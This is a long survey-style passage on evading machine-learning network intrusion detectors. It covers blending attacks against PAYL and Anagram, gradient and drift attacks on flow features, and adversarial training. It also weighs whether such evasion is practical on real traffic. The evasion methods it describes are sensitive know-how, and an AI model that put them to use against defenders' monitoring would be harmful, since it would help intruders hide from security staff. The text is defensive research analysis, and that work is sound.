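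Counting byte pairs gives PAYL some information about the order of the bytes, which helps because re-encoding an attack tends to create pairs that never occur in normal traffic. The blended packets scored higher on this version, but so did normal packets. There are 65,536 possible pairs, and a packet of 1,460 bytes contains only 1,459, so the pair frequencies in any one packet match the average poorly. To keep the false positive rate at 1% for packets of 730 bytes, the researchers had to raise the threshold from 144 to 626, which cancelled most of the benefit of counting pairs.

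### A hard problem with easy approximations

Matching byte pairs well is difficult in theory because each byte belongs to two pairs, so a replacement that fixes one pair can spoil the other. In *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, Fogla and Lee (2006) studied the general problem by describing detectors as finite automata, as Wagner and Soto had done. For a detector like PAYL, each transition in the automaton also has a probability.

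Fogla and Lee proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any one-to-one replacement of bytes will make an attack acceptable to such an automaton. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. The proof starts from a standard logic puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" can all hold together. They turned each variable into a choice between two ways of encoding a byte, and each condition into a stretch of the automaton that accepts only the encodings that satisfy it. A method that always found an acceptable encoding quickly would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. Finding the encoding that best matches a set of frequencies is at least as hard.

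NP-completeness gives a defender little protection because it concerns the hardest cases, and an ordinary attack on an ordinary web server need not be one of them. The attacker also doesn't need the best encoding, since any score below the threshold will do. For single bytes, Fogla and Lee used commercial optimisation software, which took 6.5 seconds on average and came within 0.2% of the best possible solution. Simply matching frequent bytes with frequent bytes did almost as well.

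For byte pairs, they used hill climbing. The program starts with a random encoding, changes one replacement at a time and keeps the change that lowers the score most. If it gets stuck, it changes a few replacements at random and continues. A run of 25,000 steps took about ten minutes, and the resulting attack needed three packets of 730 bytes to pass at a false positive rate of 1%. Theoretical hardness had not protected spam filters in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment either.

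### Several models at once

The attacker in these experiments knew which statistic to match. Fogla and colleagues therefore suggested counting pairs of bytes some distance apart, with the distance chosen at random during training and kept secret. A packet that matches the normal frequencies of adjacent bytes may look abnormal when the detector pairs each byte with, say, the sixth one after it. A detector could also combine several distances, so that an attack would have to look normal in most of them at once.

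Perdisci, Gu and Lee tested the combination, but not the secrecy, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*. They trained 11 models on byte pairs, each with a different gap between the two bytes, from 0 to 10 bytes, and combined their outputs by majority vote. The ensemble detected all 18 attacks in the test set, including one blending attack, at a false positive rate just under 0.5%. PAYL with single bytes needed a false positive rate of 4.02% to detect the blending attack, and PAYL with byte pairs missed it even at 11%.

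A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still have meant about 1,600 false alarms a day on this traffic. A bigger problem, as with the graph-based detectors, is that the researchers reused an old attack, which Fogla and colleagues had built to evade the byte-pair version of PAYL. One of the single models in the study did better than the vote. It sorted the 65,536 possible pairs of adjacent bytes into ten groups and caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Perdisci and colleagues thought this model might still be easy to evade, because an attacker would have only one set of statistics to match.

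Perdisci, Ariu and colleagues (2009) described *McPAD*, a later detector that also combines several models. It kept a relatively high detection rate against more advanced blending attacks, but only in some cases.

### Recording which sequences occur

PAYL's designers responded with *Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006), which records the short byte sequences that occur in normal traffic but ignores how often they occur. If a packet contains *T* sequences and *N* of them never appeared in training, its score is *N*/*T*. For example, a 1,004-byte packet contains 1,000 five-byte sequences. If 150 of them are new, the score is 0.15.

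Ignoring frequencies makes longer sequences practical. There are about a trillion possible sequences of five bytes, far too many to estimate how often each one normally occurs, but a compact table can record the ones that have appeared. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold low enough to catch every attack in their tests, the false positive rate was 0.006%, compared with 0.089% for a version that used frequencies. But a single attack in the training data can make its sequences count as normal, so Anagram first removes known attacks from that data.

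Padding that matches only byte frequencies does not fool Anagram, because the bytes come in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues adapted the blending attack by padding it with long web addresses from the target site, which consist entirely of normal byte sequences. Anagram still caught every version, because at least 15% to 20% of each packet's sequences came from the decoder and the encoded attack, and these were new. In the worst case, catching the attacks meant accepting a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

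More padding would dilute the score further. To counter this, Wang and colleagues split each packet in two according to a secret random pattern, scored the parts separately and used the higher score. An attacker who does not know the pattern cannot tell where to put the padding to make both parts look normal. The pattern has to keep runs of at least ten bytes together, or it would break up the sequences that Anagram checks. The false-positive rate stayed about the same on average but varied more from one pattern to another.

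An attacker could put only one instruction in each packet and fill the rest with normal data. To catch these packets, Anagram's threshold would have to be close to zero, and it would flag 10% to 25% of all packets. Wang and colleagues proposed sending the flagged requests to a slower, closely monitored copy of the server instead of blocking them. Genuine users would wait a little longer but still get an answer. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms if the monitored copy can recognise the attack when it runs.

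Stolfo later helped show that ordinary padding could work after all. In *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) generated padding from a statistical model of requests to the target. When the model produced the padding one byte at a time, the attack got past Anagram when it checked sequences of up to three bytes, but not when it checked sequences of five. They then used the model to pick out whole strings from real traffic, and the attack passed the five-byte check as well. It needed at least two packets, because one could not hold both the attack and enough padding.

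The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if fewer than about 25% of its sequences were new, a threshold they considered realistic for some traffic. Anagram had caught the earlier attacks at 15% to 20%. The later study also describes Anagram as scoring whole packets, so it does not show that the attack would get past a secret partition.

### When the contents are encrypted

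All these detectors have to read the payload, but encryption makes its bytes look random, with all 256 values about equally common. In 2004, Wang and Stolfo suggested that PAYL could use this flat distribution to spot encrypted connections that an organisation had not authorised. That works only while encryption is unusual. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so a flat distribution is normal, and an attack sent over an encrypted connection matches it without any blending.

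A detector can still inspect contents on the server or at a gateway that decrypts the traffic. Elsewhere on the network, it has to rely on what encryption leaves visible, such as packet sizes, the time between packets and the number sent in each direction. Many newer detectors compute their features from these measurements. Padding can change them too, but each extra byte adds to the packet length that these detectors measure, and a delay meant to imitate normal browsing also slows the attack.

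## Altering the features of network flows on public test datasets

Detectors that cannot read encrypted packets often work with flows. A flow is a summary of one exchange between two computers, such as a browser fetching a page. Software groups packets that share the same pair of addresses, protocol and port numbers (which identify the programs at each end), and turns each group into one row of a table. The row usually gives features such as the duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, the smallest, largest and average packet sizes, and the gaps between packets. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets*, the program used to make two popular public datasets calculates about 80 features for each flow.

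Anyone can download a public dataset of network flows, train a detector on it, edit some of the feature values and count how many verdicts change. Many recent experiments work this way. They are feature-space attacks, so they do not show whether anyone could send traffic with the edited features.

Careless editing can produce impossible flows, because many features depend on one another. If an attacker stretches a flow of 100 packets from 2 seconds to 4, for example, its rate has to fall from 50 packets a second to 25. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out these relationships for a dataset with 76 input features. They let the attacker change five (the duration, and the number of packets and bytes in each direction), recalculated eight others from those five, and left the remaining 63 unchanged.

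### Following the gradient or drifting toward normal

The best-known way to choose the edits is the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced for images in 2014:

> *x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original flow and *y* is its correct label. The loss *L* measures how far the detector's output is from that label, and the gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the change in loss as each feature increases slightly. The method uses only the sign of each change, so it moves every feature by the same amount, *ε*, in the direction that increases the loss.

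A gradient calculated at the starting point may be misleading further away. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient each time:

> *x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

The clip operation keeps each feature within *ε* of its original value. Researchers call versions of this method the basic iterative method or projected gradient descent.

Both forms need the detector's gradient, so the attacker must have white-box access or a surrogate model. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, used an attack that needs neither. It moves a malicious flow toward *μ*, the average benign flow:

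> *x′* = (1 − *ε*)*x* + *εμ*

The attacker only has to know what normal traffic looks like on average, much like the attacker who collected packets to evade PAYL.

Suppose a detector uses two features, packet rate and average packet size, both scaled from 0 to 1. Its score is the rate minus the size, and it flags any flow that scores 0.5 or more. An attack that sends many small packets has a rate of 0.9 and a size of 0.1, while the average benign flow has a rate of 0.3 and a size of 0.5. Moving the attack's features halfway toward the benign average gives a rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 and a size of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. This lowers the attack's score from 0.8 to 0.3, so the detector no longer flags it.

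| Version of the flow | Packet rate | Packet size | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Flagged |
| Gradient sign, *ε* = 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Accepted |
| Drift, *ε* = 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.6 | Flagged |
| Drift, *ε* = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Accepted |

The two values of *ε* are not comparable, because *ε* is the distance each feature moves in the gradient method and the fraction of the way to the average benign flow in the drift attack. The drift attack works here because the average benign flow happens to lie in the direction that lowers the score.

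### How far detection falls

Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection*, tested APELID, a detector that combines the weighted votes of one neural network and four models built from decision trees. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of simulated attacks, APELID labelled 99.70% of unaltered flows correctly. Under the fast gradient sign method, the neural network's accuracy fell from 97.54% to 1.14%, but the network has only a tenth of the vote, and APELID as a whole stayed at 99.70%. The abstract reports a fall from 99.7% to 1.14%, which combines the whole detector's initial accuracy with the neural network's accuracy under attack.

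HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that needs only a model's predicted labels, did more damage. It reduced the accuracy of the four tree-based models to between 1% and 14%, and the accuracy of the whole detector to 52.75%. On a mixture of all seven attacks in the study, APELID scored 63.26%.

Even these figures are hard to translate into a risk. In the published procedure, the researchers altered each flow separately for each of the five models, then combined the models' votes. A real attacker can send only one version of a flow, which all five models would judge. Accuracy is also an awkward measure because APELID sorts flows into benign traffic and 11 types of attack. If it mistakes one type of attack for another, its accuracy falls, but it still raises an alarm.

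Zhang and colleagues measured the share of attacks that a detector labels benign. Their target was a neural network with an accuracy of 99.78% on flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and the attacker knew its internals. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single set of changes to add to every malicious flow. With *ε* at about 0.03, it made roughly 90% of attacks pass as benign, even though the changes kept the links between features intact. An attacker could prepare such a perturbation in advance instead of calculating changes for each flow.

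Under the same restrictions, gradient methods that calculated separate changes for each flow got only about 40% of attacks past the detector. These methods could have chosen the universal change for every flow, so the lower figure must come from a poor search. A defender who had tested only these methods would have thought the detector much safer than it was.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of model on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices. One is a network that the researchers call convolutional, although they describe its layers as fully connected. The others are an LSTM (a neural network designed for sequences) and a random forest (which takes a vote among many decision trees). The researchers had white-box access to the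 neural networks. Decision trees do not provide a usable gradient, so the researchers attacked the forest with flows altered to fool the "convolutional" network.

| Accuracy on | "Convolutional" network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| Gradient sign, *ε* = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| Gradient sign, *ε* = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| Iterated, *ε* = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
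| Iterated, *ε* = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest had the best accuracy on unaltered flows, but its accuracy collapsed at the smallest change, which moved each feature by a hundredth of its standard deviation. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each branch of a tree compares one feature with a fixed value, so a tiny change can send a flow down another branch, whereas a neural network's output changes more smoothly.

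That is plausible, but the features included the time of the flow and an identification number. If the forest had learned when each attack took place, a slight shift in the recorded time could have changed its classification, and we would learn little from the result about traffic patterns. It would therefore be unsafe to choose a neural network over a forest on the basis of this result.

Some models may also be sensitive to any change, even one an attacker did not choose carefully. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, checked for this by adding random noise with the same maximum size as the attack's changes. They tested XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. Such a model learns from many tables in advance, then classifies new rows by comparing them with labelled examples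 the user supplies, without further training. The attacker could see each model's output probabilities, trained a surrogate to imitate them and ran an iterated gradient attack on the surrogate.

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack changed TabICL's verdicts 35 percentage points more often than noise did at *ε* = 0.05, but less than one point more often at *ε* = 0.5. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of infected household devices, noise alone changed 26.1% of XGBoost's verdicts at *ε* = 0.5 and the attack changed 64.7%, so the careful choice of changes clearly mattered there. The attacker could alter every feature without regard to how the features depend on one another.

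### Trees and a language model under drift

Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned to read each flow as a line of text listing each feature's name and value. They trained both on UNSW-NB15, a dataset from an Australian laboratory, and applied the drift attack to 15,000 malicious flows. They left 15,000 benign flows unaltered to measure false alarms. Without this check, a detector that flagged every flow would look perfectly robust. The false positive rates were 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa. The detection rates below are calculated from these rates and the published scores.

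| Drift *ε* | Attacks detected by XGBoost | Attacks detected by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 87% |

XGBoost did worse at 0.2 than at 0.4, so moving closer to normal traffic sometimes made an attack easier to detect. Atif and Ali suggest that a drifting flow crosses the fixed values in different trees at different points, and that some crossings help the attacker while others help the defender. They did not test this explanation.

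At *ε* = 1, the end of the scale, every malicious flow had become the same row, with its adjustable features equal to the benign average, and RoBERTa still flagged it. But an average of web browsing, email and file transfers may not resemble any of them, so RoBERTa's good results may be partly due to the attacker's choice of target. Atif and Ali acknowledge that a stronger attacker would move each flow toward a similar benign one. They also trained RoBERTa only once per dataset. It processed flows about 5,800 times more slowly than XGBoost, which is a serious drawback on a busy network.

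### Training on altered flows

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which engineers alter training examples to fool the detector, keep the correct labels and train on them. The detector learns that a slightly disguised attack is still an attack. In its standard form, this means finding the parameters *θ* that solve

> min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

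The inner part finds the change *δ* to each example that most increases the detector's loss, with no feature moving by more than *ε*. The outer part adjusts the detector to reduce that loss. Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so engineers approximate it with the iterated gradient method and repeat the search as the detector changes.

Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler version to build APELID+. They generated altered flows with HopSkipJump and another black-box attack, added 7,000 from each attack for every class of traffic, and retrained the models. They also applied feature squeezing, which rounded each feature to one of 32 values (five bits) so that tiny changes disappeared. Training took about 20% to 30% longer.

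APELID+ scored 98.73% on the mixture of attacks that had reduced the original to 63.26%, so it can recognise the kinds of altered flow it was retrained on. But retraining moves the boundary between benign and malicious flows, and an attacker can search for weak points in the new boundary. Nguyen and colleagues describe no attack designed against APELID+. One test would be to run HopSkipJump again with APELID+ as the target, requiring changes large enough that the rounding does not erase them.

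### Attacks designed against the defence

Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer takes the defence into account. Work on images showed the need to test defences against such attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting altered inputs. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others defeated 13 more defences, even though the inventors had generally tried to test them against adaptive attacks. In 2025 a group that included Carlini and Tramèr got past 12 defences for language models. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues found in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) that research on intrusion detection had only partly addressed adaptive attacks.

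*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, July 2026) describes a defence intended to spot altered traffic that has already fooled a detector. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal traffic and rebuilds unusual traffic badly. It represents 235 consecutive packets as a square black-and-white picture. The attacker knows the type of detector, trains a surrogate model, and applies the fast gradient sign method only to the part of the picture that records the gaps between packets.

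Bunzel and Siwakoti built two more checks. The first measures how much of the rebuilding error falls in the part of the picture that holds the gaps, because the attack concentrates its changes there. The second is a separate autoencoder trained only on normal timing. On traffic from household devices, the checks caught 99.7% and 98.6% of altered samples, with three false alarms in about 40,000 unaltered ones. But on one smart light bulb, the first check caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of another kind of probe.

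The high detection rates come from testing one known attack, on the assumption that the attacker did not know about either check. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker might evade both checks by keeping the timing normal and changing other fields, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. An adaptive attacker could also include the checks in the loss, so that each step lowered all the alarm scores together.

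### Faults in the test data

CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, whose researchers simulated normal activity and attacks. The 2017 recording covers 40 hours over five days. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen corrected the 2017 dataset after finding problems in how the original team generated traffic, grouped packets into flows, calculated features and assigned labels. The corrections affected more than 20% of the traffic data, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024).

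Grouping errors can easily cause labelling errors. If the software closes a flow too early, the remaining packets form a second flow. That flow may contain only the routine exchange that ends a connection, yet be labelled "attack" because its addresses and time match those of an attack.

Lanvin and others later found mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic in the same dataset, and showed in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* that such faults significantly change measured detection performance. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) also examined the 2018 dataset in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. Corrected versions of both datasets now exist, but Zhang and colleagues, for example, took their flows from the original files.

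A detector that scores 99.8% on partly wrong labels must have learned to reproduce many of the errors. If a harmless flow is labelled "attack" and an edit makes the detector call it benign, this counts as a successful evasion, even though the detector is now right. Small differences between published results, such as 99.7% against 99.9%, mean very little when some labels are wrong. Label errors are less likely to explain a fall to 10% or 50%.

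The flows may also be too easy to classify. Nassiri and colleagues looked for features that could separate benign from malicious flows almost perfectly on their own. In CIC-IDS2017, seven features, all concerning packet length, each achieved more than 97% accuracy with a single cut-off value. In N-BaIoT, one timing feature achieved 98.9%. They removed these features, as well as duplicate rows, which made up 41% of N-BaIoT. When the same flow appears in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorizing it.

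Success rates for rare attacks can be based on very few flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that CIC-IDS2017, after cleaning, contained more than 1.4 million distinct benign flows but only 104 from web attacks, 32 of which were available for testing. One more evasion among those 32 would raise the success rate by about three percentage points.

When a detector relies on a few revealing features, an experiment can overstate or understate the attack's success rate. Evasion looks easy if the attacker can edit those features, but the detector looks robust if they are kept fixed, even though they may reflect only how the laboratory recorded its traffic. In UNSW-NB15, for example, benign and malicious traffic came from different machines. Atif and Ali point out that a detector can tell the two kinds of traffic apart by a counter in each packet whose starting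 value depends on the operating system.

Tests on a second dataset can expose such shortcuts. When Atif and Ali removed only the features based on that counter, XGBoost trained on UNSW-NB15 missed 97% of attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. After they removed nine features in all, it missed 13% of attacks but flagged 27% of benign flows. RoBERTa also missed 13% of attacks and flagged 78% of benign flows. When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, both models missed more than 96% of attacks. Accuracy within UNSW-NB15 hardly changed as they removed features, so tests on that dataset alone had not exposed the problem.

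The attacks in those two datasets differ, which explains part of the failure. But *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* found similar problems between the two Canadian datasets, even though these share features and attack types. After training on the 2017 data, a random forest detected 68% of attacks in the 2018 data and XGBoost detected 24%. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest with 99.79% accuracy on one dataset did far worse on another. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites earlier work in which near-perfect accuracy fell to chance.

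A published fall from 99% to 40% therefore describes a detector tested on the network where it was trained. On a different network, the same detector might miss most unaltered attacks, so an attacker would gain much less from disguising a flow. To know the risk, an operator would have to measure both detection and evasion on recent, correctly labelled traffic from the network the detector is meant to protect.

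## Altering real traffic instead of features

A feature-space attack on a network detector is a threat only if an intruder can find packets that produce the edited features. Such packets may not exist, because the intruder controls only some of the packets in a flow.

An attacker who alters real traffic cannot change every feature freely. In an attack on a web server, many features describe the server's replies, such as the number and size of the packets it sends back, and the attacker can influence these only indirectly. Other features have a limited range. A yes-or-no flag already set to 1 cannot increase, and Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a TCP packet cannot be larger than 64 kilobytes. The attacker could easily change the destination address, but the attack would then go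 to the wrong computer.

Links between features cause more trouble. Suppose malware sends five packets of 200 bytes over two seconds. The four gaps between them average 0.5 seconds. A feature-space attack finds that the detector would accept this flow if it lasted 3 seconds with an average gap of 0.25 seconds and everything else unchanged. Nobody can send such a flow, because four gaps of 0.25 seconds add up to 1 second. To get both values, the malware needs 12 gaps and therefore 13 packets. The last column of the table assumes that the eight extra packets have 70 bytes each.

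| Feature of the packets sent | Original flow | Edited features | Flow the malware can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Average gap | 0.5 s | 0.25 s | 0.25 s |
| Number of packets | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Total bytes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,560 |
| Average packet size | 200 bytes | 200 bytes | 120 bytes |

The malware's traffic now matches the two edited values, but three other values have changed too. The detector might accept the 13 small packets, or it might rate them as more suspicious than the original five. The computer at the other end may also answer the extra packets, which would change the features of its replies.

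### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these unwanted changes side-effect features. Let *z* be the original traffic and *φ* the software that computes its features, so that *x* = *φ*(*z*). The attacker would like to add a change *δ* to *x*, but has to apply some transformation *T* to the traffic itself. The result is

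> *φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*,

where *η* stands for the side effects. In the example, *δ* is the change in duration and average gap, and *η* is the change in the other three rows. The attacker chose *δ* to lower the detector's score, but *η* can move the score either way.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. First, the attacker must be able to make the change. A sender can delay or pad its own packets but cannot rewrite someone else's replies. Second, the altered object must still do its job. If a packet's header gives a false length, the receiving computer discards the packet and the attack fails. Third, the change must survive any processing before detection, so padding would be useless if a gateway removed it. Fourth, the object should look plausible to a person who inspects it, which is difficult to test automatically.

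They also proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same limits. The reverse is not generally true. It would hold if the attacker could set every feature to any permitted value, which is roughly true of image pixels but not of network flows. A feature-space experiment can therefore help rule out real attacks, but only if the search is thorough. Zhang and colleagues' gradient methods, for example, missed changes that a universal perturbation found.

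Evasion is still possible under the four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues copied working pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones and got them past a malware detector and a hardened version of it. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average. However, their attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. The author of an app also controls the whole file, whereas a network intruder may control only one side of the exchange.

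### What an intruder can find out

An intruder who can reshape packets still has to decide which changes to make. Apruzzese and colleagues ask what an intruder who already controls a computer inside the network could realistically learn about the detector. They think the intruder is unlikely to be able to read the trained model or gain reliable access to its training data, because organisations keep both on well-protected machines. An intruder who did take over the detector would have little reason to disguise anything.

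Feedback is also hard to get, because the detector's alerts go only to the security staff. An intruder might infer the verdict if the detector automatically blocks what it flags. A well-funded intruder might buy the same product and practise on it, but would have to find out which product the target uses and imitate the target's network. Every practice attempt on the real network risks setting off another alert.

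It is more realistic to assume that the attacker knows some of the features, since most detectors of this kind measure similar properties of traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore consider the most realistic attacker to be one who changes real traffic, can guess part of the feature set and gets no feedback. Few researchers had studied such an attacker. The group's table of work published up to March 2021 lists 39 attack scenarios, and only five of them altered traffic instead of features.

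One of these five, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, came close to the realistic case. They changed packet contents while knowing only some of the features, and cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. Another, by Wu and colleagues, evaded a botnet detector in almost 80% of cases, but needed the detector's decisions on dozens of attempts. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) presented an early traffic-level attack that did not need full knowledge of the detector. In *Deep PackGen* (2023), a program learned by trial and error how to change only the packets that the attacker sends, taking side effects into account.

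### The case that evasion remains impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, are not convinced that such work has closed the gap. They set out the attacker's task as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the things needed to reach it. At the top is a malicious flow that the detector accepts. Below it are two alternatives, editing the features and editing the packets.

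Editing the features requires access to the detector's internals, so it is considered highly impractical. An attacker who edits packets instead has to keep them valid, keep the attack working, handle the side effects and work out which changes will produce the desired features. Working out those changes also requires knowledge of the features and the model, which the attacker would have to get from an insider, from guesswork or from some kind of feedback.

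They also object to studies that let the attacker submit inputs to a detector and read its outputs. Anyone with that access could try changes until one worked, without calculating gradients.

Much of this argument depends on what an attacker can achieve by guessing. elShehaby and Matrawy stress that a guess about the features may be wrong, while Apruzzese and colleagues think an expert will probably get some of them right. These views are compatible. A flow detector probably measures packet sizes and timing, but knowing that does not reveal how it weighs them. The attacker may therefore succeed, but not reliably. That is a serious problem for a spy who needs one computer to stay hidden for months, but a much smaller one for a criminal with thousands of infected machines.

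elShehaby and Matrawy identify three routes that might work in practice, each with a catch. The simplest is to pad packets blindly. In 2024 Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi tested an attacker who adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to some of the packets leaving an infected computer. This takes no knowledge of the detector and the packets remain valid. But the effect varied between detectors. Some changes made no significant difference, and padding can even make malicious traffic easier to detect. With no feedback, the attacker would not know which had happened.

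An attacker can also watch how the detector affects the network and the machine it runs on. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, made small random changes to traffic and recorded response times, dropped packets, and processor and memory use. They looked for shifts in these measurements, then used statistical tests to find the traffic features that seemed to cause them: duration, total packets, packets per second and bytes per second. Changing these four features reduced the accuracy of a random forest from 99.25% to 48%.

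elShehaby and Matrawy's objection is that side channels are unreliable, because they also vary with network load and hardware, and that long observation increases the risk of discovery. There are more basic problems. An outsider can measure response times but would not normally see a detector's processor and memory use. Heavier traffic also puts more load on almost any computer, so a link between packets per second and processor use says little about what affects the detector's verdict.

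The attack's final step appears to have edited flow features instead of packets. It added a separate amount to each feature, although packets per second must equal total packets divided by duration. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 97% to 48%. If only malicious flows had changed, precision would have stayed above 90%, so the experiment probably also altered benign flows, most of which an intruder does not control.

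The remaining option is to train a surrogate model that imitates the detector. In *Adv-Bot* (2023), Debicha, Cochez and colleagues did this for a botnet detector. They used the surrogates to choose changes in duration, packet count and byte count, then corrected the results to preserve the links between features. The attack needed no feedback from the real detector, but according to elShehaby and Matrawy, it assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's training data. Recording traffic on an infected computer would not provide that, because the attacker would see only part of the network and would not have the defender's labels. By contrast, the attacker who evaded PAYL needed only a few dozen normal packets and no labels.

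### Attacking a detector that retrains every day

Even if an attacker learns how a detector works, that knowledge may go out of date. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this with three models trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018: a fully connected neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine with a linear boundary between benign and malicious flows. They retrained the models daily on a random sample of new and earlier traffic. The attacker had complete knowledge of the first day's models and edited the features with three gradient methods.

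The table gives the results for projected gradient descent. The first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of attacks detected.

| Model | Before the attack | Attacked the same day | After one day's retraining | After two days' retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% / 100% | 75.0% / 50.1% | 94.6% / 89.6% | 92.9% / 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% / 100% | 58.4% / 92.0% | 93.0% / 96.9% | 97.1% / 98.2% |
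| Support vector machine | 99.8% / 100% | 15.0% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% |

With all three methods, every model was back above 90% accuracy after one day. Retraining had moved the models' decision boundaries, so changes calculated for the old boundaries no longer fitted. The models had not learned to recognise the attack, because the retraining data contained no altered flows.

The accuracy figures overstate the recovery. The neural network had detected every attack before the experiment, but after retraining it still missed between 10% and 14% of the altered ones. The support vector machine returned to exactly its original results under every method. That is surprising for a model still learning partly from the same data, and the test would be worth repeating on another dataset. The convolutional network detected 92% of altered attacks even on the first day. Its accuracy fell mostly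 because it flagged many benign flows, which the researchers had also altered.

A more important limitation is that the attacker never updates the attack. The experiment tests only changes based on gradients one or two days old. Someone who could learn the new model could calculate new changes, and the results don't suggest that those would fail. Daily retraining therefore helps if learning the detector takes longer than a day. It may well take longer for an intruder who has to probe slowly to avoid notice. Apruzzese and colleagues say such probing can take days or weeks.

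elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately combined a powerful attacker with the most basic form of retraining. If this defence weakens an attack based on full knowledge, they argue, it should do at least as well against more limited attackers. That does not follow for attackers who never relied on the model's details. They acknowledge that retraining will probably not affect blind padding. A surrogate attack may also survive, since it is meant to work on a model the attacker has not seen. And retraining gives an intruder a chance to influence what the detector learns next.

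### Shifting packets in time

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes a newer attack, Phantom State, that needs neither gradients nor feedback. It changes only the times at which packets are sent, exploiting the fact that many detectors in industrial networks divide time into windows and compute features separately for each.

Suppose each window lasts two seconds and an attack sends packets at 0.5, 1.2, 1.9 and 3.1 seconds. The first window contains three packets and the second contains one. If the sender delays the third packet by 0.2 seconds, it falls into the second window, and each window then contains two. The packets' contents are the same, but the packet count, total bytes and gaps between packets have changed in both windows.

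The Phantom State attacker only has to observe the malicious flow and estimate how the detector divides time. The attacker keeps each timing shift within the flow's own normal variation and below a fixed limit. Earlier attacks that avoided querying the detector generally needed more preparation. TANTRA (2022) learns the timing of normal traffic on the target network and re-times malicious packets to match. DiffuPac (2024) generates packets that blend in with recorded normal traffic, and ETA (2025) uses surrogate models to find features that matter across several model types.

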